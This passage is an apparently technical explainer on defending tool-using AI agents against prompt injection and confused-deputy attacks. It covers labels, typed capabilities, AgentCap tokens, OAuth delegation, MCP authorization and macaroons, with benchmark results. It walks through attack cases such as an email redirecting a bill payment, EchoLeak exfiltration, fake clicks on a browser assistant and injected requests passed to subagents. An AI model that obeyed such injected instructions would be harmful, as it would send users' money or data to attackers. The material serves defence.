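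Separating the models is therefore not enough without the label check in step 5. Costa and colleagues found that every planner they tested, including FIDES, which also hides untrusted text, allowed practical attacks when there were no policy checks.

The labels can also block harmless actions. Dongol modelled a CaMeL-style agent that reads private notes and an outsider's email, then asks the reading model to draft a reply. The labels keep the notes from the outsider whatever the reading model does. But the draft inherits the notes' label even if it contains nothing from them, so the monitor also refuses every harmless reply.

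In another of Dongol's examples, the program sends the outsider either 1 or 0, depending on the reading model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the check, but the outsider learns something about the notes by seeing which one arrives. The branch attack exploited the same gap in the 2016 definition. CaMeL has a stricter mode, meant to close this gap, in which labels also reflect the conditions that led to a value, but Dongol did not model that mode.

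A program written in advance is also awkward when the next step depends on what the text says, as in "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". FIDES lets its planner continue planning after each tool result. If adding a result to the conversation would lower the conversation's label, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents, so it can put untrusted text in the body of a message while the policy still requires a trusted recipient.

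If the planner needs information about the contents, it can have an isolated model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. The label records the format, and a policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action because it carries only one bit of information. This leaves little room for an injected instruction, but the answer could still determine whether the action involves Ana's landlord or her electricity company.

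With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With those policies on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. It completed more because hiding text reduced the number of calls the labels blocked. With the policies off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

FIDES doesn't try to track influence that works only through the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues left this out on purpose, because blocking it would mean barring the agent from almost any publicly visible action once it had read something secret. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES missed 23 of 40 flows of this kind, and NeuroTaint missed three. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a mathematical language for describing agents, argues that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable,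 as they are in a language model.

### Programs that won't compile if they leak

CaMeL checks labels while a program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does much of the checking before the program starts. The agent writes its actions as programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which capabilities, such as references to files or websites, each piece of code uses.

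Secret data comes in a wrapper called Classified. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function uses no capabilities. A function that counts the words in a secret contract compiles, and its result stays in the wrapper. A function that copies the contract to a public file needs a reference to that file, which is a capability, so the compiler rejects the program. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only asterisks. For tasks such as summarising, the program can send wrapped text to a separate, trusted model, whose answer also stays wrapped.

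Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model with this protection and the same 131 without it. In 120 of these trials, they paired 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 injections. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Leaks with protection | Leaks without protection |
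|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

The injections rarely worked even without protection, so they were a weak test of how much TACIT helps. Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. The better reason to trust TACIT is that the compiler applies the same rule whichever model writes the program. The trials are mainly useful for looking for flaws in the implementation.

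Protection didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with protection and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without protection may be an artefact of the set-up, because the model often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

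Writing typed programs didn't make agents much worse at other work either. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

The comparison with CaMeL on AgentDojo is less even. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed, and the CaMeL figures come from its own paper.

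| AgentDojo setting | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Office | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| Chat workspace | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable, but with o4-mini, TACIT completed far fewer of the office and chat tasks. Each system allowed one successful attack in 963 trials with o4-mini and none with Gemini. TACIT's one failure was arguably harmless. The agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel but booked the right one.

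TACIT's guarantee doesn't stop a program from revealing a secret through how long it takes to run, and the compiler can't check outside commands that the program starts. The Classified wrapper protects secrets, so it doesn't address Ana's problem, which is a false account number.

Types can express that kind of rule too. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns it in a wrapper called Trusted. The agent can't create that wrapper any other way, and the function that saves entries accepts only wrapped ones. The agent can therefore sort and filter the entries but can't save one it made up. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL did.

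A payment function could use the same kind of wrapper to enforce the list of approved payees described earlier.

### Checking the source of one argument

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap lets an ordinary agent plan and checks each call it proposes. Before a call can run, the agent must obtain a token, a short-lived digital permit that AgentCap signs to prevent forgery. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose and how many times the agent may use it. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

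AgentCap issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. It has not suspended the agent for earlier behaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Each protected argument has an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds tokens for any required earlier steps, such as checking the balance.
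7. The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of powers.

The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a fooled model would still list bill payment as the purpose. The token doesn't determine who gets the money, because the account number is still an ordinary argument. Ana's protection therefore depends on the third condition.

In AgentCap, the policy's author marks certain sources as trusted, such as the user's request and selected fields that an application controls. Free text from emails and documents is untrusted. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies, and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it. For an account number, it checks whether a trusted source contains the number, and doesn't need to trace how the model arrived at it.

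Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action in the test environment. The last column gives the drop in performance on harmless tasks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
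| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 |

AgentCap also interfered less with legitimate work than Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78.35% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, whose rules often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not foreseen. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap, because its researchers wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. They fixed the policies before the test runs, but in a real deployment users will make requests that the policy's author never saw. Each result comes from a single run.

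Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some changed only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest changed a protected argument, using a false value that arrived through an unlabelled field.

The second and third kinds are gaps in the policy, and a better model doesn't close them. The zero for GPT-5.4 is therefore probably due partly to the model not attempting calls that the policy would have allowed. An attacker who studied the policy and found a persuasive text might do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

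### Ana's bill in AgentCap

Suppose AgentCap protects the payee's account number in Ana's payments, and its policy treats her requests and the account numbers in her bank's payment records as trusted. Ana asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The assistant checks her balance, reads her mail and proposes a payment of 84 euros. AgentCap's response depends on where else the account number appears.

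| Account number in the call | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's | The stranger's email | Refused |
| The electricity company's, if Ana has paid it before | The bill and the bank's records | Allowed |
| The electricity company's, if this is its first bill | The bill | Refused |

The second case works well, as long as the policy trusts only the records of payments Ana has made. If it also trusted records of payments she had received, the stranger could put their own account number in a trusted field by sending her two cents. Even with that restriction, the stranger could still redirect the payment to Ana's landlord, whose account number is also in the trusted records, or change the amount, which the sample policy doesn't protect.

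Refusing a call can also block later, legitimate ones. AgentCap's default trust score starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With these settings, one refused payment to the stranger would lower the score to 0.56, and the assistant would need about 80 normal calls before it could pay anyone again. The stranger wouldn't get any money but could stop Ana from paying her bills.

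The first bill from a new company is the hard case, because the correct account number has the same label as the stranger's. Ana could make the number trusted by typing it herself or confirming it, but that is the job she wanted to avoid. Otherwise, the system needs labels that distinguish between senders.

Costa and colleagues describe labels of this kind, which list everyone who might have contributed to a value. Let W be the set of possible writers of the account number. Ana's policy could allow the payment only if

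W ⊆ {Ana, electricity company}.

The number in the bill has W = {electricity company} and passes, while the number in the other email has W = {stranger} and fails. But if one reading model processes both emails, its answer is labelled with both writers, and the policy blocks even the correct number. The software therefore has to give each email to a separate reading model, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for untrusted documents.

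The software also has to identify which sender is the electricity company. The name at the top of an email isn't proof, because anyone can type a name there. The software needs an address from a trusted source, such as the contract Ana signed, and a mail system that can verify that the message came from that address. Ana would then have to confirm one address instead of every new account number, and the company could change banks without having its bills refused. But if a criminal broke into the company's mailbox and sent a false bill from it, the label would correctly identify the company's address and the payment would still go to the criminal.

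## Choosing whose credentials an agent uses

Ana's bank does its own check of each payment order, using the credential that comes with it, because the bank can't see her mail or the labels that the assistant's software attached to each account number. A credential is whatever a program presents to show who it is or what it may do, such as a password or a digital token. Ana's assistant could use one of four kinds.

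| Credential | What the bank can check | What an injected instruction could reach | What the bank's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's logged-in session | The session is Ana's | Everything Ana can do on the bank's site | Ana paid |
| A service account shared by all the assistant's users | The order comes from the assistant | Everything the account can do, possibly for any user | The assistant paid, perhaps with no record of who asked |
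| A token that names Ana and the assistant and has a limited scope | Both names, the scope, the expiry time and the service the token is for | Everything within the scope until the token expires | The assistant paid on Ana's behalf |
| A capability for one payment to the electricity company | The reference is genuine and unused, and the amount is within its limit | That one payment | Which reference paid, and whom the bank gave it to |

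The session, the service account and a token valid for any payment would all allow the 84-euro payment if the stranger's email has fooled the assistant. These credentials differ in what else the stranger could reach and in how easily Ana could later work out what had happened.

### Requests from inside a session

When Ana logs in to her bank's website, the bank gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the bank can recognise her session. The cookie is a form of ambient authority because, in the web's original design, the browser attaches it to every request to the bank, even if a page on another site triggered the request.

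Suppose Ana is still logged in to her bank when she opens a page on a stranger's website, and code on that page makes her browser submit a payment form to the bank. The browser attaches her session cookie, so the bank recognises her session and sends the money to the stranger, who never needs to see the cookie. This is cross-site request forgery. The browser is the deputy because it holds Ana's authority and takes the account number from the stranger's page.

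The usual defense is to add an unguessable token to the request. The bank puts a fresh random number in each payment form it sends to Ana's browser, and refuses any order that arrives without the right number. The stranger's page can submit a form to the bank, but the browser doesn't let it read the bank's pages, so it can't find out the number. If the number is 128 bits long, a single guess has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of being right.

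This fix fails when an agent operates the browser. The assistant opens the bank's payment page just as Ana would, and the form it receives already contains the random number. It enters the stranger's account number and submits the form, and the browser sends the cookie and the correct random number. A longer random number wouldn't help, because nobody has to guess it. The number is evidence that the order came from the bank's own form, which is true here. Newer browser settings that withhold cookies from requests triggered by other sites don't help either, because this request comes from the bank's own site.

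In the forgery, the stranger writes the whole request, whereas an agent will write a valid request around a value the stranger supplies. The bank can still ask Ana to confirm the payee and amount on her phone. That works if she reads the message and the confirmation code doesn't arrive in the mailbox that the assistant reads.

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security demonstrated an attack closer to the original forgery. It examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that the assistant didn't check whether the click was real, so any other extension in the browser could fake one and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant acted with the user's own authority, through accounts that were already signed in.

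Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", because the reading then happens silently. The attack needed no injected text. The assistant relied on a signal that any extension could produce, as a bank does when it relies on a cookie alone. Checking that each click comes from the user would stop fake clicks, but it would not stop instructions hidden in an email that the user asked the assistant to read.

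People also give agents their passwords, which has much the same effect as sharing a session. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common and warns that services may then struggle to tell the agent from the person. Ana's bank would record the payment to the stranger as hers, which could make it harder for her to dispute.

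An agent that runs under a person's account on their own computer creates the same problem with files. In the 2025 experiment where a tool's description led a coding agent to hand over private files, the agent could read those files because its user could. For local agents, NIST suggests a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach.

### An employee asks for everyone's salaries

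A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose a company sets up an assistant to answer questions about pay and holidays. The payroll staff who use it need access to the whole personnel database, so the company gives the assistant a service account that can read all of it. An ordinary employee then asks the assistant to list everyone's salaries. The model writes the query, the database checks only the service account's permissions, and the employee gets the list.

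The model did what its user asked, with no prompt injection involved. This is nearly Hardy's original problem, because the employee names the records and the company supplies the permission to read them. Training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't solve this, since the employee is a legitimate user with a clear request. The developer could tell the model to show salaries only to payroll staff, but then the records would stay secret only if the model applied that rule correctly every time, including when an employee claims to work in payroll.

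Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes the same weakness in servers that offer tools to agents. A server with high privileges may carry out actions for many users without identifying which of them made each request. Its log can then record the query but not who made it.

The remedy is for the database to check the employee's permissions as well. If P is the set of records that this user may read and S is the set that the assistant's credential covers, the database should return only records in

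P ∩ S.

That might be one record for an ordinary employee, but it would be the full list for a payroll manager, without any change to the assistant.

Two kinds of leak get around this check. First, if the assistant stores what it read for the manager in a memory that all its users share, the employee can get the salaries from that memory without any query to the database. The second kind comes from combining data. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should decide whether a user may see data that an agent has aggregated. Suppose an employee who earns 3,000 euros a month belongs to a team of two, and the assistant reports only the team's average, 3,100 euros. The employee can then work out that the colleague earns 2 × 3,100 − 3,000 = 3,200 euros.

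Checking the user's permissions also wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using mail and files that its user is allowed to read. Aim Security showed that an outsider's email could lead Copilot to send some of that material out of the organisation without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Copilot used the user's authority, so every permission check on the data would have passed. Replacing a service account with user permissions stops curious employees from using the agent to see data they aren't allowed to read, but the manager's assistant can still read everyone's salaries and may also read a stranger's email.

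### Acting as Ana or on her behalf

OAuth is a standard that lets users give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The user approves the access on a page run by an authorization server, which issues an access token. The app then presents the token to the service. A token usually specifies the user, what access it allows (its scope), when it expires and which service it is for (its audience).

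The token may or may not name the app. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, distinguish impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates Ana is indistinguishable from her to the service, within the rights that the token grants. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the service can see that it is acting for her. The standard expresses this with an "act" (actor) claim, a field inside the token. A token for Ana's assistant might contain:

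```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "pay-bills",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": { "sub": "bill-assistant" }
}
```

Here "sub" is the subject, the person or program the token identifies, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Without the last field, the token would let the assistant impersonate Ana.

To get a delegation token, the assistant's software sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents the assistant. If it sends only Ana's, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Ana's token may also have a "may_act" claim that lists the programs allowed to act for her, and the server can use it to reject any other program that obtains her token. Jones and colleagues don't require authorization servers to name the actor, so a company that uses token exchange doesn't automatically get delegation.

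Naming the assistant lets the bank treat it differently from Ana. The bank could accept her order to pay a new account but refuse the same order from her assistant, which would stop the payment to the stranger. If the assistant impersonates her, the bank can't apply such a rule.

The log also improves, but only somewhat. It would show that the assistant had paid 84 euros on Ana's behalf with a valid token, and it would show this whether the money went to the electricity company or to the stranger. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reported on similar guidance, which warns that compromised agents with too many permissions can approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs. To explain the payment, an investigator would also need a record of which email the account number came from.

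A program can also use token exchange to reduce its authority, by trading a broad token for one with a narrower scope and a shorter life. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds. But cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because the exchange doesn't link them. If Ana withdrew the assistant's access just after it got a one-hour token, that token might keep working for the full hour. A short life limits this risk and the damage from theft, but it does little against injection, because the stranger's email takes effect while the assistant is using a fresh token for its proper purpose.

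### A credential for one payment

Ana's bank could instead issue a capability, a reference that permits one payment of up to 100 euros to the electricity company before the end of the month. An instruction injected through an email could not redirect the payment. At worst, it could make the assistant pay the company too early, or pay 100 euros when the bill is for 84. With the "pay-bills" token, the same instruction could make the assistant send money anywhere until the token expired.

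OAuth's ordinary scopes are too coarse for this. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more specific permissions, so an app could ask to pay a particular company a particular amount. But if the assistant fills in the request after reading the stranger's email, it may ask for permission to pay the stranger, and Ana can prevent the payment only by noticing the wrong account on the approval screen. People who see many such screens tend to approve them by reflex, which NIST calls consent fatigue, so the bank should probably show them only for new payees.

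An operating system like KeyKOS keeps capabilities itself, and programs can't forge them or copy them as text. On the web, a capability is usually a long random string, and anyone who obtains the string can use it. NIST objects to long-lived API keys partly for this reason, and also because they give broad access and often end up in logs and configuration files. The harm from theft depends on what the string permits. Someone who stole Ana's single-purpose reference could only pay her electricity bill, but the theft of a reference to her medical records would be serious. For such cases, a service can require the sender to prove that it also holds a secret cryptographic key, which makes a copied string useless by itself.

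The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, addresses the same concern. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, may give an agent a handle such as a shopping-cart ID, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument in later calls. MCP's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends checking that the handle belongs to the user named in the access token. In a pure capability system, holding the handle would be enough to authorize its use. The stricter rule is sensible here because the handle passes through the model's context, where an injection might get the model to reveal it.

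A designer can use capabilities without exposing them to the model. The software holds the reference to the electricity company and gives the model only the label "electricity". When the model writes a call using that label, the software replaces the label with the reference. An email could still cause the model to choose "landlord" instead, so the software should load only the references that the current task needs.

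### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so the protocol's rules on credentials affect a large share of agents. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) says the current version, dated 28 July 2026, turned lessons from earlier confused deputy failures into firm requirements.

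The protocol's rule on the confused deputy problem concerns a particular arrangement. Some MCP servers are proxies, or go-betweens, for another company's service, such as an online calendar. Many agent programs may connect through the proxy, but the calendar service sees a single app with one fixed ID. An attack can then go like this:

1. Ana connects an agent program that she trusts. The calendar's authorization server asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser, recording that she approved the proxy's ID.
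2. An attacker registers a different program with the proxy and sends Ana a link that starts a login for it.
3. Ana clicks on the link. Her browser attaches the cookie, and the authorization server skips the consent screen because she has already approved that ID.
4. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's program, which trades the code for access to Ana's calendar.

Ana consented to one program, and the proxy applied her consent to another. The attack doesn't involve a language model and is similar to cross-site request forgery. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a proxy to get Ana's consent for each newly registered program before it contacts the calendar service. The consent page must name the program, list the permissions it requests and show where the tokens will go. The proxy must also create a random value for each login,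 use it only once, and store it only after Ana has agreed, so that an attacker's link can't skip the page. The current version discourages the registration method this attack exploits, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

Another rule bans token passthrough, in which an MCP server takes a token meant for one service and forwards it to another. A server must reject any token whose audience is not that server, and if it needs to call the calendar service, it must get a separate token for that. Passthrough makes the logs less reliable, because the calendar service may record the request as coming from somebody other than the server that sent it. It also lets a client bypass limits the server was supposed to apply. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use that token at the others.

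Developers do make this mistake. Glama's *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* reproduces a design record for an open-source MCP server that connects agents to Nextcloud, a file storage and sharing system. The server had been passing the tokens it received straight to Nextcloud, so it reached users' data with credentials intended for the server. The record classes this as a critical vulnerability. The server's developers decided to remove every passthrough path, check each token's audience, and offer two ways of reaching Nextcloud. The default was a token that lists both the server and Nextcloud as audiences, and the alternative was to exchange the user's token for a new one under RFC 8693. The exchange is safer, because forwarding a token with two audiences still doesn't meet the current rule, which requires a separate token for the second service.

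Ana's payment to the stranger could comply with all of the protocol's rules. Her assistant would present a genuine token, issued for the right server with her consent and with permission to make payments. The rules control which program may use a credential and where, but the stranger's email changes what an authorized program does with a valid credential.

The rules also have gaps. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and servers that run on the user's own computer should normally take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program inherits when it starts. These credentials are ambient, so they are available for every call the server makes.

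Where a server does use tokens, the client should begin with few permissions and ask for more when the server refuses a call. The protocol recommends that each new request include the permissions the client already had, so that the client doesn't lose them. A token's authority therefore tends to grow as the work goes on, whereas attenuation would shrink it. But the server may decide which permissions a call needs by looking at its arguments. A bank could therefore require an extra permission whenever the account number is new. A payment to Ana's usual electricity company would go through, while a payment to the stranger would trigger a request to Ana.

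### Standards for agent identity

NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, are both still working on how agents should identify themselves. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to the person who approved that action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They are considering MCP, OAuth and several other existing standards, along with ways to track where prompts and data came from. The initial project would cover agents inside organisations and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

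The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples, not a new protocol.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an agent like any other running program that needs an identity. Each agent would have exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials that cryptographically prove the identifier belongs to it. It calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" because a key doesn't show who is using it. An IETF working group adopted the proposal, and by September 2026 a draft under the group's own name had replaced the original.

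Other drafts deal with the link between the agent and its user. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to use the "act" claim across token types, so two services may record the same delegation differently. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, proposes combining several OAuth extensions and including evidence of the user's consent. An earlier proposal for agents that act on behalf of users, Dissanayaka and Senarath's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), expired in February 2026. Developers can rely on token exchange now, since it is an established standard, but the details of agent identity are likely to change.

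Practice is further behind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, sets three conditions for any important action by an agent: someone can trace it to a person, it stays within what that person delegated, and that person can contest it afterwards. It found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three. Better identity standards would help most with tracing actions to a person. Keeping actions within what the person delegated is harder, because somebody has to turn a request such as "pay the electricity bill" into specific permissions, and Kasselman and colleagues leave that step outside their proposal.

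The draft forbids giving the language model the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. Instead, the software around the model adds the credential to each call, much as a browser adds a cookie to each request. A stranger who can influence the call can therefore use the credential without stealing it.

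## Passing authority to subagents

An agent can also pass part of its task to other agents, along with the authority to do it. Developers call the agent that assigns the work an orchestrator and the agents that receive it subagents. Splitting up a task can make it faster and cheaper to complete. But a subagent has only the information about the user's request that the orchestrator sends it, and its credential may allow more than the request requires.

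### How a summary turned into a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces one failure of this kind in six steps:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains a stranger's text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent and leaves out the read-only limit.
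5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can confirm who called it, but can't tell that an email caused the call.

The orchestrator's software has the user's request, which involves only reading, and a record that the payment request came from an email. This crucial information is not passed on at step 4, when the finance subagent receives only a request to pay from an agent whose requests it normally carries out. The finance subagent has a credential for making payments, and the orchestrator may not have been able to pay anyone itself, so the subagent is the deputy here, much like Tymshare's compiler.

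It is safer for the developer to put the limit in the credential than to instruct the orchestrator to mention it every time it passes on work, because the orchestrator has just read a stranger's instructions and may not follow the developer's. If the finance subagent can act only through a reference that the orchestrator gives it, and that reference permits only reading invoices, the payment fails at step 5 whatever the message contains.

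### Tokens that can only get weaker

In an operating system like KeyKOS, an orchestrator could limit the authority it passes on by giving the subagent a read-only reference. On the web, a capability is usually a string, so limiting it takes cryptography. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove.

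A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a code that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose a mail service has the secret key K and issues a macaroon with the random identifier n. The orchestrator can restrict it to reading invoices like this:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

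s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = invoices")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

Each signature is the key used to compute the next one. The orchestrator starts with s₀, so it can compute s₁ and s₂ without contacting the mail service. It gives the subagent the identifier, both caveats and s₂. The subagent can add a time limit by using s₂ as the next key. To remove "operation = read", it would need s₁, which it never received and can't work out from s₂. When the subagent makes a request, the mail service recomputes the chain from K, compares the final signature with the one it received, and checks that every caveat holds.

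A caveat can also require proof from another service, for instance that the user is still logged in. But the mail service has to be able to check whatever the caveat requires. It can check "operation = read" but not "only if this helps with the summary", so it would have to refuse every request with the second caveat.

Macaroons let a holder add restrictions but don't make it do so. An orchestrator that a stranger has fooled could pass on the original macaroon with s₀. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore leaves the narrowing to the software around the agents. At each handoff, the software computes

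S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ),

which means that the recipient's scope is the overlap between the previous agent's scope and what the recipient's role allows. The finance role might allow reading invoices and making payments. If the orchestrator's scope for this task is only reading invoices, the overlap is reading invoices, and the finance subagent can't pay anyone until a task that includes payments comes along.

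### A chain of three agents

AgentCap, whose check on the source of each argument appeared earlier, also has a rule for delegation. Let a token's action be a, its resource r, its budget of calls b, its expiry time e, and the number of further handoffs it allows d. An agent may create a new token from its own only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where the marks refer to the new token. The last condition means that every chain must come to an end. A separate policy specifies which types of agent may delegate to which. The sample policy in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's paper lets supervisors delegate to workers, with a maximum depth of 3.

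Suppose an orchestrator passes some of its authority to a finance subagent, which passes some to another subagent that adds up the totals, and the policy allows both handoffs.

| Holder | Action and resource | Calls | Expires | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read invoices | 10 | 12:05 | 2 |
| Finance subagent | Read invoices | 6 | 12:03 | 1 |
| Totals subagent | Read invoices | 2 | 12:02 | 0 |

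Now the finance subagent reads the stranger's message and tries to give the totals subagent a token for bank transfers. AgentCap blocks this because both the action and the resource have changed.

When the totals subagent uses its genuine token, AgentCap checks every handoff back to the token the policy engine issued. It verifies the signatures, compares the limits and checks that nobody has revoked any token in the chain. Tokens also work only in the session they belong to. In controlled tests, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Because these attempts all broke AgentCap's rule, blocking them is evidence that the code enforces the rule, but not that the rule is strict enough.

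The rule compares each new token with its parent and ignores the parent's other children. As written, it would let the finance subagent give six calls to each of three subagents, 18 in total. This matters more for payments. If a token allows one payment of 84 euros and three subagents each receive a copy, they could spend 252 euros unless the gateway also counts payments across the whole chain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the missing condition that the children's budgets together must not exceed what remains of the parent's. The software also has to update the balance in one indivisible step, so that two subagents can't claim the same money at once.

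AgentCap's rule is also less flexible than a macaroon. The resource has to stay the same, so the orchestrator can't turn permission to read the invoices folder into permission to read one invoice. The rule also covers only authority that one agent passes to another. The finance subagent could still request a payment token directly from the policy engine, and safety would then depend on AgentCap's other checks, including its check on where the account number came from.

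### Recording the holder, the purpose and the ancestry

*DelegateGuard* describes a gate that keeps a detailed record of each grant of authority. A grant specifies who holds it, its purpose, which operations the holder may use, which kinds of data the holder may move, where the data may go, and how many more times the authority can be passed on. Each grant also links to its parent, the grant it was delegated from. An action goes ahead only if it fits every part of the holder's grant and nobody has revoked that grant or any of its ancestors.

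In the paper's main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a hidden clause instructing the agents to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. The worker's grant only lets it transform the text and send it to the user, so the gate blocks any message to the outside address. If the orchestrator tries to create a grant that includes that address, the gate blocks the grant before the worker starts.

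The holder field stops one agent from using a grant that belongs to another. Purposes have a hierarchy, so formatting a contract summary falls within summarising the contract. The purpose gives weaker protection because the agent declares it. In the tests, though, attackers gained nothing by choosing a convenient purpose, since the limits on data and destinations still applied.

The researchers compared several defences in complete workflows with scripted agents, including email triage, code review and customer follow-up. They tested each defence on 45 attacked workflows and 45 harmless ones. They counted a leak when the simulation delivered secret data to a place the attacker could see.

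| Defence | Attacked workflows with a leak | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks secret content | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On these figures, DelegateGuard does no better than a simple list. It did better in ten other tests, where it blocked every action and the list permitted them all. In five, a worker tried to carry on after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. Stopping the first five depends on recording ancestry, because the worker's own grant still looks valid after the orchestrator's has gone.

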